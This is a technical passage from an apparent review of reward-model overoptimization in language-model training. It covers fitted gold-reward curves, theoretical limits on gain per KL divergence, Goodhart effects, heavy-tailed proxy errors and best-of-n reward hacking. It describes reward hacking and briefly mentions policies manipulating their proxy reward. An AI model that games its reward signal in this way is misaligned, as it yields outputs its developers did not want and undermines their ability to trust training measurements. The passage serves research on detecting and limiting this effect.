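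Rafailov and colleagues reported that the logarithmic formula fitted the win rates accurately, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic fit. Their quadratic was in KL divergence, whereas the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues is quadratic in its square root, d. Without a constant term, their quadratic has the form d²(a − bd²). For small changes to the policy it rises with d², although the gain should be proportional to d. With d and the gain scaled to their values at the peak, it becomes x²(2 − x²), which is only 0.12 at x = 0.25 and falls to −0.56 by x = 1.5.

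The researchers added that a quadratic in d and the logarithmic formula had similar errors. Their result is therefore good evidence for plotting gold reward against the square root of KL divergence, but it gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic formula to the quadratic.

We would expect a tie from data this noisy. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. If the best policy gains 20 points over the initial one, the two scaled shapes differ by 1.9 points at x = 0.5 and by 2.8 points at x = 1.5. A single measurement would separate them only near x = 2, where they are 12 points apart.

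Some of the runs may have gone that far. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. By contrast, the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization, so its curve is of little use for determining the shape of the decline. Separate errors for each model size might have revealed a difference between the formulas, but Rafailov and colleagues gave only the overall comparison. They also didn't report testing the formulas on points left out of the fit.

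The dependence on model size looks different from Gao and colleagues' result, where the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the experiments aren't equivalent. The 2022 experiment used a larger policy with the same proxy reward model. In a direct alignment algorithm, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so the later peak could come from better reward modelling.

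The researchers repeated the fits with the KL divergence in the other direction, averaging over the initial policy's responses. They approximated this divergence using the held-out preferred summaries, because the initial policy had trained on similar responses. The curves closely resembled the earlier ones. This is reassuring about the rise and fall in gold reward, but it also shows how flexible the formula is, because the two divergences can differ greatly once a policy has moved far from the initial one.

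The gold standard was also less closely tied to the training data than in 2022, when a single gold model supplied the labels and scored the results. Here people supplied the labels and GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries, so a policy could win less often because it had learned human preferences that differ from GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Rafailov and colleagues found similar rises and falls with another model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They plotted those results but did not report fits.

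### Fitting win rates

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, but neither formula keeps its values in that range. Both formulas also start at zero, whereas the initial policy wins some of its comparisons, so a fit has to subtract the initial win rate or estimate it as a third coefficient. Rafailov and colleagues did not specify which they did.

Suppose the initial policy wins 40% of the time and the best policy wins 60%. Beyond the peak, the parabola reaches a win rate of zero at x = 2.73, and the logarithmic formula reaches it at x = 4.32. Both formulas predict negative win rates after that, but a real win rate has to level off, which makes the decline look gentler. This could favour the logarithmic formula for a reason unrelated to changes in answer quality.

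One remedy is to fit the log odds of winning, log [p / (1 − p)], which have no bounds. In the example, a parabola in the log odds that starts at a win rate of 40% and peaks at 60% gives a win rate of about 6% at x = 3. A parabola in the win rate itself, with the same start and peak, gives −20%.

The choice between win rate and log odds matters little for win rates between about 30% and 70%, where the relationship between the two is nearly linear. A fit in that range can treat a win rate much like a reward, but a fit that includes badly overoptimized policies can't, and those policies are the most informative about the shape of the decline.

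### Reproductions and newer experiments

Refits of this kind appear to be rare. Most later studies plot gold reward against KL divergence and compare the curves by eye, without estimating α and β or reporting an error. Studies of newer models and algorithms have so far added little direct evidence about either formula.

Coste and colleagues came closest to repeating the original 2022 experiment. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. When they varied proxy size and the amount of training data, gold reward under best-of-n followed trends similar to those in the original experiment. They described this as a qualitative reproduction and fitted neither formula.

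Their best-of-n curves stop at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 GPUs. Even then, they found overoptimization difficult to observe, and they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons in the reproduction partly to make it visible. A refit to their data with correct labels would have had few points past the peak, where the formulas differ most, so the curves with mislabelled data would be better suited to a refit.

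They also trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the resulting curves differed. The proxy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Averaging such curves at equal d doesn't change the form of either formula, because both are linear in α and β, but it hides that some proxies peak within the measured range and others don't.

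For PPO, Coste and colleagues also measured KL divergence differently, by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio. This quantity is always positive and less noisy than the log ratio itself, but its average is close to the KL divergence only when the policy has changed little. In the earlier two-response example, it gives 0.29 nats instead of 0.37.

The error can be much larger for whole responses. If the log ratio has a normal distribution and the true divergence is K, this estimator gives K + K²/2 on average, which is 60 when K is 10. If the estimator is instead applied separately to 100 tokens with a true divergence of 0.1 nats each, the estimates sum to 10.5 on average. The error therefore depends on whether the log ratios are squared before or after they are summed over tokens. Squaring the log ratio of the whole response would stretch the right-hand side of the plot, making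 a parabola in the true d look more like the slowly falling logarithmic curve. Comparing the formulas therefore requires reliable estimates of both KL divergence and gold reward.

More recent work has the same gap. Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with an online version of DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new pairs for a judge to compare. In one set of runs, they lowered the penalty λ from 0.1 to 0.002, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo points. The KL values plotted at those peaks were 0.061 and 0.887. Because weaker penalties generally gave higher gold ratings over the tested range, these runs are of little use for estimating where the gold rating would start to fall.

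Raychev and colleagues did not fit a curve to these points, and they advised against reading a precise trade-off from them. They had smoothed the KL values before saving them, and some of the saved values were negative. Their fit for model sizes has an R² of 95.2% but does not include KL divergence as a variable.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports errors for fitted gain curves, measured against human ratings. On 1,589 curves from SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, a descriptive fit had a mean absolute error of 0.0093. On 200 curves that used GPT-4o as the proxy, the error was 0.0064. The errors are averages over five values of the paper's optimization variable d, from 0.005 to 0.10. These values are close to the starting point, where any smooth curve is nearly straight and many formulas fit well. Low errors there are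 useful for predicting the first gains from optimization, but they don't test how well either formula describes the peak.

Researchers have also fitted simple curves to training reward as a function of training time in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others written for the same prompt. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward approaches a plateau exponentially, with a timescale that grows as roughly the 0.3 power of model size. It derives that curve as a special case of a model of the training dynamics. This curve never turns down, so it can describe the reward that GRPO is optimizing but not a gold reward that rises and then falls.

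## Why reward rises with the square root of KL divergence

In the refit by Rafailov and colleagues, d worked better than KL divergence as the horizontal axis. The small-change approximation explains the square root only near the initial policy. At larger distances, the upper limit on how much any policy can raise mean reward at a given KL divergence also contains a square root.

### An upper limit on the gain

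Mroueh derived this limit from the entropy inequality, also known as the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the response,

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log E₀[e^h],

where E_π is the average over the optimized policy's responses. To see why, reweight the initial policy by e^h. The KL divergence of π from this reweighted policy equals the right side minus the left side, and KL divergence is never negative.

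The rest takes four steps.

1. Let h = t(r − μ), where μ is the initial policy's mean reward and t is any positive number. Dividing the inequality by t gives gain ≤ KL/t + (1/t) log E₀[e^(t(r − μ))].
2. Assume that reward is sub-Gaussian under the initial policy, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of some normal distribution. Formally, there is a σ for which log E₀[e^(t(r − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2 at every t. (This σ measures spread and has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model.)
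3. Substituting gives gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t, so we can pick the t that makes the right side smallest. That is t = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) = √2 σd.

With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, t = 1 and t = 4 both give a limit of 2.5, and t = 2 gives the lowest limit, 2.

The derivation does not depend on how the policy was produced, so the limit applies to best-of-n, PPO and any future method. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed it. Exceeding it requires starting from a policy whose rewards have heavier tails.

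Rewards confined to a range of width w are sub-Gaussian, with σ at most w/2. In the earlier two-response example, σ is 1/2, and the limit is the same straight line that the small-change approximation gave. The actual gain therefore never rises above that line.

### A normal reward reaches the limit

An upper limit could be far above anything a policy can achieve. For a normally distributed reward, exponential tilting reaches it exactly.

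Suppose reward under the initial policy is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies its density by exp(r/λ). Completing the square in the exponent shows that the result is again normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/λ. The gain is therefore σ²/λ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal spread is the squared difference in means divided by 2σ², which here is σ²/(2λ²). Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward, so this is also the KL divergence between the policies. Eliminating λ gives

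gain = σ√(2·KL).

With σ = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.5 gives a gain of 2 at a KL divergence of 2 nats. Halving λ doubles the gain to 4 and quadruples the KL divergence to 8 nats.

Best-of-n comes close to the same line. If reward has a standard normal distribution, the gain is the expected maximum of n independent draws.

| n | d | Expected maximum | Gain divided by d | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
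| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.28 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 1.30 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 1.32 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 1.33 | 94% |

For tilting, the gain divided by d is always √2, or about 1.41. For best-of-n, this ratio rises by only 4% between n = 2 and n = 1,000, and approaches √2 very slowly as n grows. The gain in proxy reward is therefore almost proportional to d over the range of a typical experiment. If gold reward initially rises with proxy reward, its curve also starts with a term linear in d, the αd in the best-of-n formula.

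The limit also gives a rough check on fitted values of α. If gold reward is roughly normal among the responses to each prompt, no policy can gain more than √2 (about 1.4) within-prompt standard deviations per unit of d. A fitted best-of-n α well above 1.4 in those units would suggest a problem with the scaling or the fit.

Best-of-n does so well because it is a form of exponential tilting. Its multiplier at quantile u, n·u^(n−1), equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), which is the multiplier of the tilted policy for a reward of log u with λ = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal when reward is a linear function of log u. Such a reward has a ceiling and a long tail of poor responses. Best-of-n does worse when reward has a long upper tail. If reward has an exponential distribution, for example, best-of-1,000 gains 6.5 standard deviations, while the most any policy could gain at that KL divergence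 is 8.1.

### From proxy reward to gold reward

The limit also applies to gold reward, with gold reward's own σ, but the limit only rises as d increases. Mroueh therefore also derived limits on gold reward for a policy that optimizes a proxy.

The first concerns exponential tilting. The policy that is optimal for the proxy at penalty λ can't beat, on gold reward, the policy that is optimal for gold reward at the same λ, once both have paid the penalty. Rearranging that comparison gives

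gold gain ≤ proxy gain − λ log E*[exp(e/λ)].

Here e is how much the proxy overestimates a response, relative to its average overestimate under the initial policy, and E* is the average over the gold-optimal policy's responses. The subtracted term lies between the average and the largest overestimate, and moves toward the largest as λ falls.

Mroueh then assumes that this term is at least δ times KL*, the KL divergence of the gold-optimal policy. In other words, overestimation gets worse in proportion to the distance from the responses that trained the proxy. This gives

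gold gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) − δ·KL*.

If the two KL divergences are equal, as they are when both rewards are normal with the same spread, the right side is d(√2σ − δd), the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The match is weaker support than it looks, because the assumption directly supplies the quadratic term and the result is only an upper limit. The result also concerns the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and for reinforcement learning they chose the logarithmic formula.

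Under best-of-n sampling, if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response, the gold gain can differ from the proxy gain by at most 0.5ε at n = 2 and just under 2ε at n = 1,000. Proxy reward never falls as n grows, so gold reward can't drop by more than 4ε from its peak. Gold reward can fall a long way only if the proxy is badly wrong on some responses.

### The exact gain and the Jeffreys divergence

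Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, challenged the square root. The researchers, at Apple, replaced the upper limit with an exact expression for the gain of the optimal policy. Their proof starts from the same expression for the reward as DPO,

r = λ log(π/π₀) + λ log Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging r over the tilted policy gives λ·KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ log Z. Averaging it over the initial policy gives −λ·KL(π₀ ‖ π) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

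gain = λ[KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. The identity holds without any assumption about the tails of the reward distribution. In the two-response example, moving A from 50% to 90% corresponds to λ = 0.455, and the two KL divergences are 0.37 and 0.51. Their sum times λ is 0.40, which is the actual gain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this result disproves the √KL scaling seen in earlier experiments, and that no policy can achieve the square-root limit. The normally distributed reward is a counterexample to both claims. Its KL divergence is σ²/(2λ²) in each direction, so the Jeffreys divergence is σ²/λ². Multiplying by λ gives σ²/λ, which is the gain found above and equals σ√(2·KL).

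The two expressions look different because the new one contains λ, which must shrink as the KL divergence grows. The gain therefore isn't proportional to the Jeffreys divergence. For a normal reward, λ is proportional to 1/√KL and the Jeffreys divergence is proportional to KL, so their product is proportional to √KL.

The identity shows that the square root isn't a universal law. The table gives the largest possible gain for three reward distributions, each with a standard deviation of one. The first has two equally likely values, the second is normal, and the third is exponential, with many low values and a long upper tail.

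| d | Two values | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 11.5 |

At small d the three nearly agree, as the small-change approximation predicts. The two-valued reward reaches its ceiling at d = 0.83, where the policy always produces the better response. The exponential reward is not sub-Gaussian, and at large distances its gain grows almost in proportion to KL divergence. Mroueh's paper also covers sub-gamma rewards like this one, which have somewhat heavier tails. Their limit has an extra term, c·KL, where c depends on the tail.

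For moderate distances, expanding the tilted policy's gain and KL divergence in powers of 1/λ gives

gain ≈ s(√2 d + γd²/3),

where s is the standard deviation of the reward and γ is its skewness. A symmetric reward has γ = 0 and no quadratic term. A reward with a longer lower tail has negative γ, so even perfect optimization of that reward gives a slightly concave curve. This could explain part of the slight bend in the proxy-reward curves that Gao and colleagues could not fit with a straight line, although they did not report the skewness of their proxies.

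A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and can't be exactly normally distributed. The square-root formula can still be accurate over the range of an experiment if the maximum possible reward is far enough above the rewards reached in that range.

### How close training comes to the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed that if a policy is optimal for reward r, its gain in any reward r′ is the covariance, under the initial policy, between r′ and exp(r/λ)/Z. Researchers can estimate this covariance from the initial policy's responses without training anything. If r is the proxy and r′ is the gold reward, this covariance gives the gold-reward curve for perfect optimization against the proxy.

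In their experiments, r and r′ were the same reward model. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt, calculated the largest possible gain for values of λ between 0.01 and 10, and compared it with the gains from best-of-n, PPO and GRPO.

The experiments covered two tasks. The first used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with a reward model that scored safety. Both the policy and the reward model came from Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The second used TL;DR, the collection of Reddit posts from earlier summarization studies, and both models were based on Pythia with 1 billion parameters. For best-of-n, n went up to 10,000, and the KL divergence was estimated with the method of Beirami and colleagues instead of the usual formula. For PPO and GRPO, there were 56 training runs with different hyperparameters.

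| Largest gain in reward | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

These maxima cover KL divergences up to 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR. The researchers left the two best PPO runs on TL;DR out of their main comparison because the measurements were noisy. The run they plotted reached 0.187, or 48% of the limit. They reported that best-of-n stayed on or near the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

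The 98% and 99% figures probably overstate how close best-of-n comes to the limit. When λ is very small, the estimated limit puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring response in the pool of 10,000. Best-of-10,000 also selects the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, so the two rewards must nearly match at the highest KL divergences. The estimated KL divergence can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the BeaverTails range stops just short of that. For a standard normal reward, such an estimate could not exceed 3.85 at 9.14 nats, although the true limit is 4.28. The researchers also found that small pools underestimate the achievable reward at high KL divergence. The agreement at lower KL divergences is better evidence, because the estimate there depends on many responses.

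Best-of-n falls further below the limit when rewards vary more on some prompts than on others. It uses the same n everywhere, so its KL divergence is about the same on every prompt. Tilting with a single λ produces a larger KL divergence on prompts where rewards vary more, which is where a given KL divergence raises reward the most. Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the rest. Best-of-1,000 then achieves 84% of the limit, compared with 94% when the standard deviation is the same on every prompt. The results on BeaverTails and TL;DR suggest that this loss was small on those datasets.

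It is harder to attribute PPO and GRPO's shortfall to the estimate, because underestimating the limit would make them look better than they are. Poor tuning could still explain some of the shortfall. On BeaverTails, a PPO run's best gain ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 depending on the hyperparameters.

### A separate formula for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached its optimum and rewards were roughly normal, proxy reward would rise linearly with d, slightly faster than under best-of-n. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that optimal reinforcement learning needs a formula with a different shape from the best-of-n one, and it does not yield the log d term.

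Actual training stops short of this optimum. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that a policy's penalized reward falls short of the best possible value by exactly λ times the policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. For example, suppose reward is standard normal and a policy at 2 nats gains 1.5 instead of the possible 2. With λ = 0.5, its penalized reward is 0.5 instead of 1, so its KL divergence from the tilted policy is 1 nat.

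In this example, tilting would have achieved the same gain of 1.5 with 1.1 nats, about 56% of the KL divergence. The other 44% is the kind of excess that Gao and colleagues saw when reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward.

To turn the best-of-n parabola into a logarithmic curve, the useful fraction of the distance d would have to shrink as training goes on. If that fraction were fixed at c, the best-of-n formula would become d(cα − c²βd), which is still a parabola. When the two curves are matched at their peaks, the useful share of the KL divergence would have to fall by about two-thirds between a quarter of the peak distance and twice the peak distance.

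Some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning may come from updates that have nothing to do with reward, which can accumulate over a long run. In that case, α and β in the reinforcement learning formula would partly describe PPO and its settings, and a more efficient algorithm would have different coefficients even with the same proxy and gold models. The experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues can't settle this, because they measured only the reward that the policies were optimizing. But these updates are unlikely to explain the whole difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

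## Why gold reward turns down, and when it does not

The fall in gold reward must come from the proxy's errors, because the maximum reward a policy can gain keeps rising with KL divergence. The shape of the fall depends on how those errors are distributed among the responses that optimization favours.

### Noise and failures outside the training data

Gao and colleagues interpreted their coefficients using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds. They linked α to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, and β to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails outside the conditions where it was accurate.

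Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the gold reward plus random error. The responses with the highest proxy reward then owe part of their scores to luck. Let X be the gold reward and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward s is

E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

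Suppose X and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with a proxy reward of 2 then have an average gold reward of 1, and responses with a proxy reward of 4 have an average of 2. If the noise Z had a variance of 3 instead, those averages would be 0.5 and 1. More noise makes average gold reward rise more slowly with proxy reward, but it never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues proved that the identity also holds approximately when the noise stays within a narrow range around its mean.

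Their measured gold reward did fall, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another effect was involved. They expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible. For example, longer answers might always be better in the reward model's training data, and the model might learn to reward length in general. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. If this explanation is right, β decreases for larger proxies because larger proxies are more robust outside their training data.

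The interpretation of α is less direct. Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues treated the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They also noted that repeated retraining would not change any effect captured by α, because the predicted benefit of retraining comes from the β term.

The taxonomy's other two kinds play a smaller part. In causal Goodhart, a feature such as length correlates with quality without causing it, perhaps because well-informed writers write more. Selecting for length doesn't improve the answers, and Gao and colleagues expected this to affect their curves much as noise does. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted formulas might not hold for models that can.

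### Whether the two effects separate

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that there is no reason for Goodhart effects to separate so neatly into two terms. Gao replied that the part of regressional Goodhart that satisfies the identity's assumptions can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

For reinforcement learning, the split between the α term and the β term depends on the unit of KL divergence. With the earlier example values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, and KL measured in nats, the peak gain of 3.1 is an α term of 10.3 minus a β term of 7.2. If the same curve is written in units of 100 nats, the α term is 3.2 and the β term is 0.1. If the β term were read as extremal Goodhart, the effect would be large in one unit and negligible in the other, even though the policy and its answers are the same.

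The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, but the gap in slopes depends on the scale of the proxy. In the example with equal variances, proxy reward rises twice as fast as gold reward. Halving every proxy score removes the gap and makes the proxy an accurate predictor of average gold reward. The recalibration step in the 2022 experiment shrinks overconfident scores in much the same way. If independent noise were the only error, recalibration should have removed most of the gap, so the remaining gap is hard to attribute to such noise.

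### Heavy-tailed errors

The identity assumes normal or tightly limited noise, so it does not cover a proxy that occasionally makes enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

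The method is to produce extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose the initial policy's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The reward then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. A new policy raises the probability of exceeding a given t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| t | Share of responses above t | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
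|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

A higher t gives the same gain at a smaller KL divergence, because the responses become rarer as fast as their scores rise. Replacing 10 with a larger number would give a larger gain, and the KL divergence would still shrink toward zero as t rises.

Gold reward can't rise with proxy reward if its tails are light. In the second row, if gold reward is roughly normal, its mean can rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations, because the limit is √2 standard deviations per unit of d. Kwa and colleagues used the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the outcome in which proxy reward grows without limit and gold reward ends up no better than under the initial policy. They extended the proof from distributions of scores to language models trained by RLHF.

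Such policies are possible, but training does not necessarily produce them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during ordinary penalized training. They expected more trouble when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence at a target, because a policy can then raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme, without increasing the KL divergence. They noted that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem.

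If errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's mean gold reward instead grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they modelled optimization as keeping only responses above a proxy threshold. As the threshold rises, mean gold reward grows without limit under sufficiently light-tailed errors but returns to its starting value under heavy-tailed ones. Heavy-tailed errors can make gold reward rise and then fall because moderately high proxy scores partly reflect good answers, while extreme scores almost always reflect extreme errors.

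But independent noise of any shape can't lower gold reward below its starting value. If the error doesn't depend on gold reward, a better response always has a better chance of a high proxy reward. Best-of-n and exponential tilting raise a response's probability more the higher its proxy reward is, so on average they favour better responses or make no difference. Gold reward can fall below its starting value, as both fitted formulas predict at large distances, only if errors are larger for worse responses.

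Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion (Starling). They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing that text 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise mean reward by only about 0.02.

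Light-tailed independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the errors are not independent, because responses that exploit the proxy may have features that make them worse by the true standard. They also said that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

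KL divergence alone doesn't determine gold reward, because two policies at the same distance from the initial policy can have made completely different responses more probable. A formula in d can therefore work only for policies that a particular method produces with a particular kind of proxy.

### A toy derivation of the parabola

When errors do depend on the response, a toy model produces the best-of-n formula exactly. This model doesn't come from the 2022 paper.

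1. Let u be the proxy reward, with a standard normal distribution under the initial policy. Let the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward u be au − b(u² − 1). Subtracting 1 inside the brackets makes the overall average zero.
2. Optimize by exponential tilting, which keeps the distribution of u normal with a variance of one and moves its mean to √2·d.
3. The average of u² is then 2d² + 1. Substituting both averages gives

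R(d) = √2·a·d − 2b·d².

This is d(α − βd) with α = √2·a and β = 2b. In this model, a measures how well the proxy tracks gold reward among ordinary responses, and b measures how quickly the relationship bends at extreme scores. If the only error is independent normal noise and gold reward has variance one, b is zero and a is the correlation between proxy and gold reward.

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the coefficients are α = 0.99 and β = 0.2. Average gold reward is highest for responses with u = 3.5, and fewer than one in 4,000 of the initial policy's responses have a higher u. A training set of 90,000 comparisons would contain about 40 such responses, so the proxy would have little data from which to learn that gold reward declines there. Best-of-n gives a similar curve. At n = 1,000, the gain in gold reward is 1.31, compared with 1.22 for tilting at the same d.

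The derivation is only weak support for the formula, because it assumes a quadratic to get a quadratic. Any smooth curve that starts at zero looks like a straight line plus a quadratic term close enough to the origin, but higher terms matter farther out. Adding a cubic term, c(u³ − 3u), to average gold reward adds 2.83cd³ to the curve. With c = 0.01, this changes the gain by 0.03 at d = 1 but by 0.41 at d = 2.43, the distance of best-of-1,000. The model therefore explains why a parabola is a reasonable first guess, but not why the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted up to n = 1,000 still predicted gold reward at n = 60,000.

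The toy model doesn't explain the logarithmic formula either. Its curve has a finite slope at the origin for any reasonable relationship between proxy and gold reward, so d(α − β log d), whose slope there is infinite, can't be exact. The formula could be a good approximation at large distances if average gold reward fell roughly like −u log u at high proxy scores, but the model gives no reason to expect this. Gao and colleagues gave no derivation of the d log d term, and neither Mroueh's limits on gold reward nor the theorems of Kwa and colleagues provide one.

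### Four patterns under best-of-n

Other relationships between proxy and gold reward give curves with no peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a proxy that overrates every response by the same constant. It still ranks responses in the same order as gold reward does, so a larger n never lowers mean gold reward.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to classify the possible curves. They identified four patterns:

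- gold reward improves steadily;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it declines from the start.

Their analysis expresses gold reward as a function r(u) of the proxy quantile u. Mean gold reward under best-of-n is then the average of r(u) under the density n·u^(n−1) from the earlier KL calculation. Treating n as continuous and integrating by parts gives the rate at which gold reward changes:

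∫ r′(u) × (−log u) × uⁿ du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

This is a weighted total of the slopes of r. The weight is never negative and is largest at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.999 for n = 1,000. So whether more samples help depends mostly on whether gold reward still rises with proxy reward among roughly the top 1/n of responses. If r rises up to the 99th percentile and then falls, gold reward improves as n grows until most of the weight is past that point, and then declines.

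Khalaf and colleagues stated that for any bounded true reward, the curve either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That is too strong. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 37th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Mean gold reward is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.37ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

Gold reward rises from 0.54 at n = 1 to 0.71 at n = 3, falls to 0.27 at n = 30, rises again to 0.69 at n = 300, and then falls toward zero. The proof relies on a theorem about a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

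The four patterns are the only possible ones if r(u) changes direction at most once. This condition is plausible for an average over many prompts but not for a single prompt, as the earlier riddle about sponges, tornadoes and potholes suggests. Khalaf and colleagues also proposed identifying the pattern from the slope of r at its two ends. The slope at the top determines whether gold reward rises or falls at very large n, but the slope at the bottom doesn't determine the direction at n = 1, because the weight there is spread over the whole range of proxy scores.

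Under the same condition, exponential tilting can also produce only the four patterns. So in theory, gold reward under an ideal form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could also rise steadily, or fall before it rises.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one Reddit post and made the proxy agree with the true reward except among its highest scores, where a higher score meant a worse response. As n increased, true reward rose and then fell. They also tested a softened version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a candidate other than the top-scoring one. When the disagreement affected only the top 5% of responses, this version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. So a proxy that is right about 95% of responses can still do harm at an n people use in practice.

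They also trained small proxies on comparisons from a gold model, following Coste and colleagues, and located the peak in the runs where gold reward turned down. Their method finds the n at which the rate of change above is zero. It needs gold scores for a sample of responses, but it doesn't assume the curve is a parabola in d.

### Correct and incorrect answers

On problems with checkable answers, gold reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n in this setting as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

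Suppose the proxy rewards of correct answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μw and standard deviation σw. A second sample raises accuracy if μc is greater than μw and lowers it if μc is smaller. For large n, the highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations, so the top-scoring answer eventually almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, even if that group has the lower mean. The four combinations of which group has the higher mean and which has the larger standard deviation give the same four patterns. For example, if correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and then falls toward zero as n grows.

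Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives the n at which incorrect answers catch up:

n = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

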